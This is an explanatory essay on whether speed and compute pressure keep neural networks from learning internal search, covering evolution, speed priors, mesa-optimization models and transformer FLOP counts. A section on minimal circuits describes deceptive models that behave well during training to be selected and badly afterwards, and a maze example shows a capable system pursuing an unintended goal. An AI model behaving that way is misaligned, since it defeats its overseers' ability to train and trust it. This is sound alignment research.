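# Biological cost pressures and the compute costs of neural networks

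## Why is biology used in arguments about speed pressure on neural networks?

Speed pressure is any influence that favours algorithms that use less computation or time when they run. Engineers put artificial neural networks under speed pressure when they cap a network's size, limit how long it may work on an answer, or penalise it for each extra step. Animal brains evolved under similar pressures. Nervous tissue burns energy, a genome can hold only a limited number of instructions, and an animal that reacts late may die. Yet some animals plan ahead. Researchers in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, disagree about whether speed pressure would keep a neural network from learning to search through possible actions, and both sides have used these facts about biology in their arguments.

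### Networks and what they cost

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called parameters. In a simple layer, the network multiplies a list of 1,000 input numbers by a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of parameters, which gives 1,000 output numbers for the next layer. A forward pass is one run through all the layers. Engineers measure the work in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is a single addition or multiplication. The layer above has a million parameters and needs about a million multiplications and a million additions, or roughly two million FLOPs per pass. Parameters take up storage even when the network isn't running, while the network performs its FLOPs again on every run. The time a pass takes depends on more than the number of FLOPs, because the multiplications within a layer can all happen at once but each layer must wait for the one before it. The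 number of steps that must happen in sequence is the network's serial depth.

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model makes one forward pass for each token it writes, adds the token to the text, and runs again, so a 500-token answer takes 500 passes, one after another. A token budget limits how much the model may write, including its reasoning, before it must answer. This also limits FLOPs and serial steps.

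Training sets the network's parameters. The usual method, gradient descent, runs the network on examples, measures the error, calculates how a small change to each parameter would alter that error, adjusts all the parameters slightly to reduce it, and repeats this many times. Training compute is the total number of FLOPs this takes. Inference is the use of the trained network, normally with its parameters fixed. A developer can therefore get good behaviour by using more compute in training or on each use.

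### Search and learned heuristics

One driver crossing a town might use a map to add up the minutes on several routes and take the shortest. Another, who has made the trip for years, might turn left at the church and go straight over the bridge from habit. The first driver is searching, which means evaluating several candidate actions or plans at run time and choosing among them. The second is following a learned heuristic, a rule acquired beforehand that maps a situation to a response without comparing candidates.

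Search takes more computation at the moment of use. With two choices at each of ten junctions there are 1,024 possible routes, and checking them all would delay a driver's departure. A habitual driver has already learned a route over years of trips. This is pre-computation, meaning optimisation done before use so that less is needed while running. But if a bridge closes, a driver with a map can rule out every route that crosses it and pick another, while the habitual driver still drives to the closed bridge.

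Speed pressure and description-length pressure, which favours algorithms that can be specified in fewer bits, can push in opposite directions. A driver who memorised a separate route between every pair of 1,000 addresses would need nearly a million routes, counting each direction, while a single map and a method for reading it would cover them all. Alignment researcher Evan Hubinger drew the same contrast on AXRP, Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast. He said that a lookup table that matches the behaviour of a searching program is very large and very fast, while the searching program is small and slow.

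Most real cases fall somewhere between the two drivers. For example, a person may use habit to narrow the options to three and then compare those three. Writers also disagree about what "search" means. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search*, an essay from August 2022, uses the word only for a process that evaluates multiple candidates before returning the best one, and counts a process as more search-like the more candidates it evaluates. A commenter on the essay preferred a much wider meaning, in which search is any general method that takes in a problem from a broad class and returns a plan that solves it. Such a method might split the problem into subproblems and hardly compare finished plans at all. *Searching for Search*, an essay published a few months later, says that the field does not really know what search is. Below, "search" without qualification has the narrow sense,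 which suits a question about computation because each further candidate adds more of it.

### Why the difference matters for alignment

A system that compares candidates needs a criterion for comparing them. A driver who chooses the fastest route on a map might take a different road if she compared routes by fuel use or scenery instead. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that internally searches a space of possible outputs or plans for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle, but it is not an optimizer because its designer did the optimizing.

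A base optimizer is the process that selects a learned algorithm. For neural networks, this is usually gradient descent. A mesa-optimizer is a learned algorithm that itself optimizes for some objective, called the mesa-objective. Engineers choose the base objective, which is the score that training rewards, but they don't specify the mesa-objective. Training finds one that does well on the training examples, and more than one may do so.

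Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with a network that learns to find its way through mazes and earns a reward whenever it reaches a door. Every door in training is red, so the network may learn the objective "reach a door" or the objective "reach something red", and either one earns full reward. The two objectives lead to different behavior in a new maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors. A network that relies on a bundle of heuristics may just get lost in an unfamiliar maze, but one that searches can work out a new route to the wrong target. On AXRP, Hubinger said the combination to fear is a model that stays capable in new situations while it pursues something nobody wanted.

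It is unclear how closely search and coherent goals are linked. Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure to have a coherent objective, but they admit in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for one. Still, if some pressure in training reliably left networks with only heuristics, it would prevent one way of ending up with a capable system that has the wrong goal. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesised that a penalty on running time would disfavour mesa-optimizers.

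### The precedent of evolution

Arguments about speed pressure use biology because, as Hubinger said on AXRP, humans are the only example of a highly intelligent and capable system produced by a training process. Natural selection can be read as a base optimizer that scores organisms by their reproductive success. On this reading, a plant carries out heuristics that selection fixed in advance, while a human also searches for ways to reach human goals. Most people care little about how common their genes are, and some decide to have no children. Hubinger and colleagues offer this as an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof, but do not expect it to survive close scrutiny. On AXRP, Hubinger also warned that humans are not machine learning models and that thinking too much about them can lead one astray.

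Biology has two optimisation processes, one inside the other. Natural selection changes genomes across generations, and learning changes a single brain within one life. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, describes a cycle in which the members of a generation together perform many billions of steps of learning, they die and their learning is lost, and differences in reproduction slightly shift the balance of traits in the next generation. Pope thinks the comparison with AI training is a bad one. Computer models copy this arrangement. In *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning* (2021), the simulated genome holds a network's connection strengths at birth and a number for each connection that sets how far experience can change it. Each simulated life lasts 400 trials of 50 time steps, and an evolutionary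 algorithm then adjusts the genome. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (2025) points out that some methods for training artificial networks have the same structure. An inner loop tunes the parameters to a task, then the method discards the tuned values and passes only information about how the starting values should change to the outer loop. The Astral Codex Ten essay *Willpower, Human and Machine* describes evolution as first installing behaviours directly and later installing drives such as hunger, which leave the animal to work out how to satisfy them, for example by getting the cheese from the fridge.

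### The dispute

One side holds that limits on computation should select against search. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues that gradient descent tunes a computation whose size engineers have already fixed. Its example is a network limited to 50 sequential steps, 100 million multiply-adds (a multiplication followed by an addition) per step, and 100 kilobytes of working memory. That allows five billion multiply-adds, or about ten billion FLOPs, per forward pass. Each candidate the network evaluates uses part of this budget that a better set of heuristics could have used. The network that scores best within the budget may therefore be a diffuse bundle of heuristics.

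The other side points out that human brains evolved under severe cost pressure, yet humans still plan. *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) describes decision-tree search as the main framework for modelling how people do it. One reader of the 2022 essay objected that search seems central to what humans can do, and that anyone who denies this ought to describe a comparably capable algorithm that does no search. The essay's author answered that humans owe their success to language and imitation, which let knowledge accumulate across generations, rather than to individuals' ability to weigh options. As an example of ability without search, the author named AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II at a very high level and, in the author's judgement, very likely does so without evaluating many possibilities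 before it acts. The reader was not persuaded, which is reasonable, since search can still be useful even if culture matters a great deal.

On AXRP, Filan raised the same difficulty with Hubinger, asking in what sense a person is an optimizer when much of their day is reflex, habit or following the calendar. Hubinger replied that comparing many options before every movement would be a very poor use of computation, but that people clearly do search at least some of the time, and may use those occasions to revise the heuristics they live by. This answer partly supports both sides, since the computation that search requires does seem to have made it rare in human life but has not eliminated it. The difference between rare search and no search matters to people worried about AI systems, because a network that searches only occasionally still needs an objective to search by.

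In *Musings on the Speed Prior*, Hubinger uses the brain to argue that strongly favouring fast algorithms in training may be compatible with high ability. The brain has a lot of easily accessible memory but computes very slowly in series, so what it learns should lean towards fast algorithms and memorisation, and it still solves hard problems. He acknowledges, however, that nobody knows how much of the brain's ability depends on its other features. The argument is about ability and leaves open whether the capable algorithms use search.

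### Four pressures and a test of relevance

In these arguments, "cost" covers at least four biological pressures. Brains use energy, which an animal has to get from food. A genome is too small to specify each of the brain's connections individually. Predators and prey have little time to react. Learning takes time and exposes a young animal to risk while it is still unskilled. Each pressure resembles a constraint in computing, such as FLOPs, parameters, limits on response time or training compute, so it is tempting to treat a finding about the biological pressure as a finding about the computing constraint.

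A biological case is evidence about neural networks only if the biological pressure affects the algorithm in the same way as the pressure to save compute. If a brain used nearly as much energy at rest as during deliberation, for example, scarcity of food would have selected against large brains but barely against long deliberation. Planning in such an animal would be poor evidence about a language model that uses additional compute for every token of reasoning. It might be better evidence about a network that performs the same number of FLOPs on each forward pass whether its parameters implement search or a heuristic.

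The test also rules out some apparent evidence that pressure to limit computation eliminates search. Plants do not search, but they have no nervous system in which deliberation could have evolved and then been lost because it required too much computation. Their heuristics therefore provide almost no evidence about the effects of that pressure.

Humans are the hardest case for the test. *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* includes the caveat that evolution, besides selecting against heavy computation, had to pass everything through a small genome, and so favoured algorithms with short descriptions, such as search. Hubinger and colleagues had noted the same "information funnel" in 2019 and added that deep learning has none, because training sets the parameters directly. If they are right, the two pressures acted on the human brain in opposite directions, and the fact that people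 plan doesn't by itself show what speed pressure does to a network whose parameters were never encoded in a genome. The reader who defended the importance of search thought the essay overestimated the genome's role.

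## What do the theoretical arguments say that a price on computation does to search?

If the genome pushed human brains towards short algorithms while hunger and predators pushed them towards fast ones, the human case mixes two effects. These are easy to separate in theory. Algorithmic information theory, a branch of mathematics that measures an object's complexity by the length of the shortest program that prints it, has a formula for each pressure, and many of the theoretical arguments about search start from those formulas.

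### The speed prior

A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing any data. Solomonoff's prior, from the 1960s, is the standard example of pure description-length pressure. It gives a program $p$ the weight $2^{-|p|}$, where $|p|$ is the program's length in bits, so each extra bit halves the weight. Running time doesn't affect the weight, so a 100-bit program that needs a billion years gets the same weight as a 100-bit program that finishes at once. In *The Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber (2002) objected that Solomonoff's prior therefore gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute, and proposed an alternative that discounts such data.

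Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, define a version that is easier to work with. The cost of a program is its length plus the logarithm of its running time $t$:

$$\text{cost}(p) = |p| + \log_2 t(p)$$

The weight is then $2^{-|p|}/t(p)$, and doubling the running time costs as much as adding one bit of code.

Suppose a 100-bit program runs for $2^{30}$ steps, about a billion, and a 120-bit program prints the same output in 32 steps. Solomonoff's prior gives the shorter program about a million times the weight of the longer one. The formula above gives totals of 130 for the shorter program and 125 for the faster one, so it favours the faster one by a factor of 32. But Filan and colleagues also show that Schmidhuber's original prior is equivalent, up to a constant factor, to a weight of $2^{-2|p|}/t(p)$, which counts length twice. The totals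 are then 230 and 245, so this prior favours the slower program again. Anyone who claims that "the speed prior" would rule out some algorithm has to say how that prior weighs program length against running time.

*Exorcizing the Speed Prior?*, an essay from the alignment literature, works out how a mild penalty of one bit per doubling of running time affects brute-force search. Suppose the answer to a problem is 20 bits long. A program can store the answer, which adds 20 bits to its length, or try all $2^{20}$ possibilities (about a million), which adds a 20-bit penalty for running time. The totals are equal, so the program that searches never scores better than the one that stores the answer. The essay calls this argument "very fake" because it assumes that the only way to beat brute force is to build in knowledge that takes up as many bits as it saves.

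A commenter gave a counterexample to the assumption. To solve a system of linear equations in which every unknown is 0 or 1, brute force needs time exponential in the number of unknowns, while Gaussian elimination, which cancels unknowns one at a time, needs only polynomial time and a short fixed program. But the counterexample shows less about search than it seems to, because Gaussian elimination computes the solution directly without comparing candidates, so it isn't a search in the narrow sense.

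The tie also depends on there being only one problem. If 1,000 such problems arrive as input, storing the answers takes 20,000 bits. Searching for each in turn takes about $2^{30}$ steps, which a logarithmic penalty on time counts as 30 bits, plus the length of the search program. Search therefore has a much lower total once there are enough problems. A penalty proportional to the number of steps, like an electricity bill, would count much more heavily against search.

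### Size, depth and time

*Musings on the Speed Prior* lists four other measures of speed. Two apply to circuits, which are networks of logic gates without loops. Circuit size is the total number of gates, and circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. The other two apply to programs, and count either the average number of steps over some distribution of inputs or the maximum over all inputs.

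These measures rank a lookup table, a heuristic and a search differently. In the earlier example of a town with 1,000 addresses and nearly a million routes between them, a circuit that holds the whole table needs gates for every route, so it is very large. But it is also shallow, because about 20 yes-or-no decisions narrow a million entries down to one. Searching through 1,024 candidate routes also takes many gates, but a circuit can evaluate all of them in parallel and then pick the best in ten rounds of pairwise comparison. A penalty on depth would therefore have little effect on this kind of search. It would heavily penalize a search in which the result for one candidate determines which candidate to check next.

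| | Lookup table | Heuristic | Search over candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description length | very long | grows with the number of rules | short |
| Circuit size | very large | small | grows with the number of candidates |
| Circuit depth | shallow | shallow | shallow if candidates run side by side, deep if each depends on the last |
| Maximum time | short | short | long |
| Average time | short | short | long, unless search is rare |

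The last two rows matter for anything that searches only occasionally. A driver who runs a 10-step habit on every trip, and adds a 10,000-step search on one trip in a hundred, averages 110 steps a trip, against 10,000 for a driver who searches every time. The first driver's maximum is slightly worse, at 10,010 steps. A penalty on average time therefore favours rare search, whereas a cap on maximum time gives no reason to search rarely, since steps below the cap aren't penalised. Circuit size behaves like the cap, because the gates are there whether or not a given input needs them.

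In the *Musings*, Hubinger notes that a strong enough penalty on depth or time leads to memorisation, with every answer stored in a table. A commenter on the essay pointed out that physics limits this somewhat. The amount of memory within reach in time $t$ grows at most with $t^3$, so fetching an entry from a table of a million takes time proportional to the cube root, 100, rather than the base-2 logarithm, 20. Penalising circuit size has a milder effect, since the number of gates is itself a kind of description length. Hubinger thinks circuit size is the most promising of these measures because it balances short against fast programs without a weighting to tune.

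Even when speed pressure doesn't lead to memorisation, it favours shortcuts that work only on the training examples. Hubinger imagines training a model to predict balls bouncing around a box. If each ball in training only hits the same few neighbours, the shortest program checks every pair of balls for collisions, because that rule needs no exceptions. With 100 balls, that means 4,950 checks at each moment. A faster program checks only those neighbours, but it fails once the balls mix. The shortcut wouldn't work on training data in which the balls mix often.

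### The hypothesis of 2019

Hubinger and colleagues applied these ideas to learned search, arguing that a penalty on description length should favour mesa-optimizers and a penalty on running time should disfavour them. In their example, listing every turn of a long, complicated maze takes a lot of bits, while a general method for solving mazes is fairly short. A base optimizer that selects hard for short programs might therefore produce a general maze-solver even if training only ever included one maze. They also reason that a mesa-optimizer delegates optimisation to run time, so a penalty on running time pushes the base optimizer to do that work beforehand and install the resulting heuristics.

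They also offered a conjecture, which they label speculative, that the smallest or shallowest circuit that solves a problem can never be a mesa-optimizer.

In the maze example, the form of the time penalty determines whether it favours the general solver or a stored list of turns. Suppose the route has 1,000 left-or-right turns, and the solver takes 500 bits of code and needs a million steps. The formula of Filan and colleagues gives the solver a total of about 520 bits and the list a little over 1,000, so it favours the solver despite penalising time. If each step instead added a hundredth of a bit, the solver's million steps would add 10,000 bits, and the list would be favoured. The hypothesis that a time penalty disfavours search is plausible, but it holds only for some penalties and some mazes.

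### A model of where the optimisation happens

The same paper gives a simple model of why a learned algorithm might search. It measures optimisation in bits, where one bit halves the set of remaining options, so choosing the best of 1,024 routes takes ten bits. Suppose an environment has $N$ situations, each requiring a completely different policy. The base optimizer can apply $P$ bits of optimisation, where $P$ is roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It can use $f(x)$ of these bits to build a learned algorithm that does $x$ bits of optimisation itself in each situation it meets. The remaining $P - f(x)$ bits go into tuning the policy directly and must be spread over all $N$ situations.

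The bits of search don't need spreading, because the algorithm aims all of them at whatever situation it is in. Each situation thus receives $(P - f(x))/N$ bits from training and $x$ bits from search, and the best amount of search is

$$x^* = \arg\max_x \; \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x$$

subject to $f(x)$ not exceeding $P$. More search is worth buying as long as one more bit of it costs the base optimizer less than $N$ bits. At the optimum the slope of $f$ equals $N$.

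Hubinger and colleagues leave $f$ unspecified. For illustration, let $P = 1000$ and $f(x) = x^2$, so that stronger searchers are increasingly hard to build. The slope of $f$ is then $2x$, which gives $x^* = N/2$. With two situations, the best amount of search is 1 bit, which only raises the total for each situation from 500 bits to 500.5. With 20 situations, the best amount is 10 bits, and the total rises from 50 to 55. The best amount of search keeps growing with the number of situations until it uses the whole training budget, at $x = \sqrt{1000}$, or about 31.6 bits.

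In this model, the best amount of search doesn't depend on $P$. Ten times as much training doesn't reduce it, because the extra bits still have to be spread over the $N$ situations. The extra training reduces only the share of the work that search does.

The model has no charge for running the search. The 2019 paper does not add one, but it takes a single extra term. If every bit of run-time optimisation costs $c$ bits' worth of performance, the quantity to maximise becomes $(P - x^2)/N + x - cx$, and the solution is

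$$x^* = \frac{N(1-c)}{2}$$

A price on computation proportionally reduces the amount of search that is justified, and a greater diversity of situations raises it again. At $c = 0.5$, 20 situations justify 5 bits of search instead of 10, and 40 situations are needed to justify 10 bits.

| Situations ($N$) | Bits per situation with no search | Best search, no price | Best search, $c = 0.5$ | Best search, $c = 0.9$ |
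|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 500 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| 20 | 50 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| 40 | 25 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 200 | 5 | 31.6 (limit) | 31.6 (limit) | 10 |

When $c$ reaches 1, each bit of search costs as much as it brings in, and no amount of diversity makes it worthwhile.

Two of the simplifications in this extension could make it understate how much a price reduces search. The first is the choice of $f(x) = x^2$, which means the first small amount of search takes almost nothing to build. That is probably wrong for gradient descent, which improves a network by small steps. Hubinger and colleagues note that a large part of a search algorithm may have to be in place before it improves performance at all. If $f(x) = 10x + x^2$, so that even the first bit takes something to build, the solution becomes $x^* = (N(1-c) - 10)/2$. With 20 situations and no price, the best amount is 5 bits. A moderate price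 of $c = 0.5$ reduces it to zero, whereas the same price only halved search in the first version.

The second simplification is the flat price per bit. A brute-force search must double the number of candidates for every extra bit, so the FLOPs it uses grow as $2^x$. If each candidate reduces performance by a thousandth of a bit, then with $f(x) = x^2$ the best amount of search for 20 situations falls only slightly, from 10 bits to about 8. But the best amount can never exceed about 10.5 bits, however diverse the environment becomes, whereas enough diversity can make up for any flat price below 1. A searcher that finds good options from fewer candidates would raise this limit, which is why the efficiency of search matters so much in the later arguments.

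The most doubtful assumption in the original model is that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. Real situations overlap, and a heuristic that works in half of them gets more out of each bit of training than the division by $N$ allows. The paper acknowledges that $N$ is vague, because it depends on how finely one divides the environment, and that the model makes many questionable assumptions. It presents the model as a sketch of why diversity should favour mesa-optimization. The idea is now standard enough to appear in teaching material such as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), which explains that a model facing a wide variety of inputs may do better to plan its way to a good answer than to memorise one for every situation. A 2025 survey of safety problems, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, goes further and judges it very likely that planning at inference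 time will arise as capabilities increase. Both describe the benefit of search but leave out the model's $c$.

### Fast search does not find fast algorithms

Some alignment researchers hoped that if speed pressure selected the fastest program for a task, it would rule out deception, in which a model behaves well during training in order to be selected and then behaves badly afterwards. A deceptive model has to spend time working out whether training is over, and an honest model doesn't. Paul Christiano had asked whether the fastest program could ever be deceptive. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, Hubinger used an argument about search to answer that it could, under certain assumptions.

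Hubinger's argument begins with tasks such as "classify this image according to this training data". The data differ each time, so nobody can work out the answer beforehand, and Hubinger thinks the fastest way to solve all such tasks is probably some form of machine learning, which searches for a model that fits the data and then runs it. He then supposes that for at least one task this search finds a deceptive model. Next he combines the tasks into one, in which the starting state determines which original task the program faces and the program must reach a certain average score. The smallest circuit for the combined task is the same as the smallest circuit for the collection, so it performs the same search and, on the task where that search finds a deceptive model, runs that model.

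Selecting an inner search for speed doesn't ensure that it returns fast models. Someone in a hurry to write a program will choose the one that is quickest to write, which may run slowly. Likewise, the fastest search returns whichever model is easiest to find, and Hubinger expects that to be a simple one. Alignment researchers have separate reasons to distrust simple solutions. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that a bias towards them can lead to dangerous behaviour even where the training data identify aligned behaviour as the best, because human values involve so many exceptions and edge cases. Hubinger describes the difficulty of getting a fast search to look for fast models as one of "forwarding the guarantee", and leaves open whether some other measure could overcome it.

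A commenter noticed that the proof doesn't use any property of deception or even assume that the circuit searches. It shows that if a minimal circuit for a collection of tasks has some property on one of them, then a single task exists whose minimal circuit also has that property. Hubinger agreed that the result is more general, and said that the details about search serve to make the premises plausible. The argument about search therefore depends on whether the fastest program really would search.

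Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, doubted it. People use machine learning for image recognition because they can't write a program that solves it directly. If they could, that program would be faster. Shah argued that selecting for the fastest program removes unnecessary computation, including search, and leaves the result that the search would have found. With several tasks, the program could first identify which one it faced and then run the best policy for it. At the extreme, it could be a giant lookup table.

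Hubinger replied that a learning algorithm takes fewer gates than a giant table once there are enough tasks, because the table keeps growing and the learning algorithm doesn't. He also argued that even if only speed matters, some sets of tasks are too large to store. His example was finding the lowest point of an arbitrary convex (bowl-shaped) function, and he would be surprised if any method were much faster than gradient descent on all such functions. Shah accepted that a table fails on an infinite set of inputs, but he still expected the fastest solution to be a collection of very good heuristics. He thought a program learns at run time when its designer didn't know enough to write the heuristics down.

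Hubinger seems right that tasks defined by new data need some computation at run time, since pre-computation can't use data that don't exist yet. But that computation doesn't necessarily have to compare candidates. For example, an exact formula can fit the best straight line to a set of points without trying any others. Shah's expectation could hold in a modified form, with fixed procedures that process the data directly, and the minimal-circuits argument would then lose its premise.

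### A fixed budget and what search displaces

Ivan Vendrov's *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* rejects the premise for present-day networks. He thinks people expect search because they think like programmers, who write short programs because their time costs more than computer time. With no limit on computation, the shortest program is usually some form of explicit search. His extreme example is bogosort, which sorts a list by shuffling it until it happens to be in order. It may be the shortest sorting program, but it needs 3.6 million shuffles on average to sort ten items.

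Gradient descent instead works within a fixed computation budget, so a network that searches gives up the better heuristics it could have had with the same computation. In the model above, $c$ represents this loss, which varies between domains. Where the world has many regularities, heuristics are good and $c$ is high. Vendrov's exception is domains with few exploitable regularities, such as randomly generated mazes, where a network gives up little or nothing by searching. A bias towards simplicity could then favour search, and he expects a network to learn it.

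His argument concerns only search, so gradient descent might still produce a network that pursues a goal through control rather than search, as a thermostat does when it compares the actual temperature with the desired one.

John Wentworth, whom Vendrov had quoted as an opponent, replied in *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022). He thinks people who call search wasteful wrongly picture a program that generates complete plans and throws the bad ones away. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store instead looks at the calendar first, because free time is the tightest constraint, and then chooses a shop near wherever they will be. Wentworth counts this as search too, because he uses the word broadly to mean general problem-solving.

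Wentworth's main point is that general methods exist for producing heuristics that reduce the computation needed for search. One method is to drop some constraints and solve the easier problem that remains. In a maze, ignoring the walls leaves a straight line to the exit, and the length of that line is a useful guide to which corridor to try first. A\*, a standard route-finding algorithm, uses such estimates to decide which partial routes to extend. Wentworth also observes that these heuristics depend much more on the surroundings than on the goal. For example, it makes sense for someone short of time to check their calendar first whether they are planning a holiday or a dentist's appointment. A network that had learned a few of these heuristics could use them for many goals, which spreads the effort of learning them.

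Vendrov said that this moved him substantially towards expecting inner algorithms that look like A\*, despite their computational overhead, and he added it to his essay's caveats. This is a considerable concession, because A\* compares many candidates and so counts as search in his own narrow sense. In the extended model, a heuristic that rules out most candidates reduces the computation needed for each bit of search. Heuristics and search then no longer compete for the same limited computation, since some heuristics make search practical.

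Vendrov did not accept Wentworth's argument from compactness. Wentworth had claimed that training favours short algorithms because an algorithm that needs fewer parameters leaves the rest free to vary, so more settings of the network implement it and training is more likely to land on one. Vendrov replied that if this were true, engineers should be able to compress a large language model to a tenth or a hundredth of its parameters, but in practice, as of 2022, performance dropped sharply after about a factor of two. He believes that training finds general solutions because it favours parameters with small values, which is different from favouring short programs. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, had unpublished mathematics suggesting that the two might be nearly equivalent, and Vendrov said that this would change his mind.

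More recent theory supports part of Wentworth's claim. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes 2025 work by Mingard and colleagues on networks that compute simple yes-or-no functions. When the researchers set the parameters at random, the networks tended to compute functions with short descriptions, whichever random distribution the researchers used. But this bias is toward simple functions, meaning simple mappings from inputs to outputs. A lookup table and a search that always give the same answers compute the same function, so the bias doesn't favor either one.

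The choice between search and its alternatives would depend on how many parameters each one takes up inside the network. Joe Carlsmith's report *Scheming AIs* distinguishes this count from the length of the algorithm written as ordinary code. He finds the parameter count more relevant, because a network that uses fewer parameters for one job has more left for others. The two measures can differ greatly for search. In code, one short loop can repeat a step a thousand times. A network that runs once from input to output normally has separate parameters for every layer, so it needs a new copy of the step for each repetition and loses much of the advantage of a short program.

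This probably explains the reservation in Vendrov's concession. Wentworth had argued that search is recursive, since finding a route from Los Angeles to Seattle involves finding one from Los Angeles to San Francisco, and one general method can do both. Vendrov agreed that this favours search, but only in recurrent networks, which feed their output back in and reuse the same parameters. He noted that the popular transformer architecture was not recurrent. He is right about a single forward pass, but a language model that writes out its reasoning runs the same parameters again for every token and reads what it wrote before. It therefore meets his condition, though each pass takes more FLOPs and time.

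Thane Ruthenis, commenting on Wentworth's essay, argued that an agent in the real world, whatever its architecture, keeps meeting circumstances that it could not have memorised a response to. If failure is fatal, this creates direct pressure towards general problem-solving. Wentworth accepted this as an important omission. In the model, it corresponds to a very large $N$, where training can contribute almost nothing to any single situation in advance, and search is worthwhile unless the penalty on its computation is nearly as large as its benefit.

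## Which biological quantities correspond to parameters, FLOPs, training compute and tokens?

The extended model of search used one number, $c$, for the whole run-time cost of a bit of search. A real network has several costs, which fall on different people at different times, and a real animal also has several. To match them up, we start with how engineers count computation in a transformer, the architecture of nearly all large language models.

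### Counting FLOPs in a transformer

Most of a transformer's arithmetic is multiplying lists of numbers by grids of parameters, which takes two FLOPs per parameter, as in the 1,000 by 1,000 layer in the first section. A model therefore needs about $2N$ FLOPs per token, where $N$ is the number of parameters active for that token.

Training takes about $6N$ per token. How To Scale Your Model's *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of an online guide for engineers, derives the figure by following a single grid. The forward pass takes 2 FLOPs per parameter. Gradient descent then works backwards from the error, and spends 2 more FLOPs per parameter on finding how the error would respond to a change in that parameter. The last 2 go on finding how the error would respond to a change in the grid's inputs, because the layer before needs that result for its own calculation. EleutherAI,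 a non-profit AI research group, gives the same rule. If $T$ counts the tokens a model processes, the totals are:

$$\text{FLOPs in use} \approx 2N\,T_{\text{use}} \qquad \text{FLOPs in training} \approx 6N\,T_{\text{train}}$$

Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, has 70 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, so it needs about 140 billion FLOPs per token. An answer of 500 tokens takes 70 trillion FLOPs. If the model first writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning, the total is 770 trillion. A model a tenth of that size needs a tenth as many FLOPs in both cases.

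| | 500 tokens | 5,500 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 7 trillion FLOPs | 77 trillion FLOPs |
| 70 billion parameters | 70 trillion FLOPs | 770 trillion FLOPs |

Computation grows roughly as model size times answer length, so a small model that reasons at length can use about as much as a large model that answers at once. Either shrinking the model or shortening its answers can cut computation by 90%, but the two constrain the model in quite different ways.

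The rule leaves out attention, the step in which a transformer compares each new token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the length of the text. How To Scale Your Model calculates that attention takes as much arithmetic as everything else combined only when the number of tokens in the text reaches about eight times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers representing each token. For a model with a width of 8,000, that happens at about 64,000 tokens. Each extra token therefore takes about the same compute as the last in short texts, but gradually more in very long ones.

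The number of FLOPs also doesn't determine how long an answer takes. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, counts four matrix multiplications in each layer of a standard transformer that must happen one after another. Llama 2 70B has 80 layers, so it performs 320 of these steps per token and 160,000 for a 500-token answer. The arithmetic can be spread over more chips, but the chips must exchange results after each step, and the exchange gets slower as their number grows. Erdil shows that beyond a certain number of chips, adding more makes the model slower. Spending more on hardware therefore buys more parallel FLOPs but does much less to speed up steps that must happen in sequence.

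### When parameters and FLOPs come apart

In a model like Llama 2, the number of parameters determines the FLOPs per token. In a mixture-of-experts model, the FLOPs depend on how many parameters are used for each token. Each layer contains many alternative blocks of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. *What Does a Token Cost?* (2026) uses the example of Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, which runs 8 of the 128 experts in each layer. About 3 billion of its roughly 30 billion parameters are active at a time, so it needs around 6 billion FLOPs per token, while a model of the same size without experts would need 60 billion.

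The saving applies to training too. *MoRE* (2026) counts six FLOPs per active parameter per processed token, so an expert that the router skips adds no FLOPs. *Parameters vs FLOPs* (2025), a study of how such models scale, likewise estimates compute per token from the active experts and the router.

Extra experts let a network store more without computing more per token. That should help an algorithm that relies on many learned rules, such as a lookup table, but it does little for one that has to compare many candidates within a pass. The Qwen router picks eight experts for every token, easy or hard, so the network saves no compute by using a simpler algorithm on easy tokens.

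### Three routes from a cost to an algorithm

Even a large cost can have no effect on the algorithm a network learns. There are three main ways a cost can affect it.

One compute constraint is a fixed budget, the case Vendrov described, where search takes up room that heuristics could have used. Engineers set the depth and width before training, and the network performs the same multiplications whatever values training gives its parameters. Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch (2026) point out in *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* that conventional hardware carries out every operation regardless of how strong a connection is, so redundant connections take no more compute to run than useful ones. The fixed depth also rules out any algorithm that needs more consecutive steps than the network has layers.

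The training objective can also penalize each token a model writes. Suppose a model earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses 0.0001 points per token. Using 1,000 extra tokens to compare more candidates then loses 0.1 points, so it raises the expected score only if it increases the chance of a correct answer by more than ten percentage points. The penalty applies to every training example, including those where the model is far below any token limit. A later section covers experiments with such penalties.

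The remaining route is selection among finished systems. Developers train several models and release the ones that perform well for the money, and customers pick the cheaper of two models that do the job equally well. This changes which networks people use, but gives gradient descent no information about which internal computations to drop. A developer whose model is too expensive has to respond, for example by building a smaller one or adding a token penalty, so market selection often acts on algorithms through a budget or a penalty.

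Natural selection and the market both choose among finished systems, but natural selection is more sensitive to small differences. It acts on enormous numbers of animals over many generations, and their survival directly changes the inherited design, so even a tiny disadvantage can shape a species over a long enough period. Customers choose among a modest number of models that differ in many ways at once, so they could easily overlook a slight advantage in efficiency.

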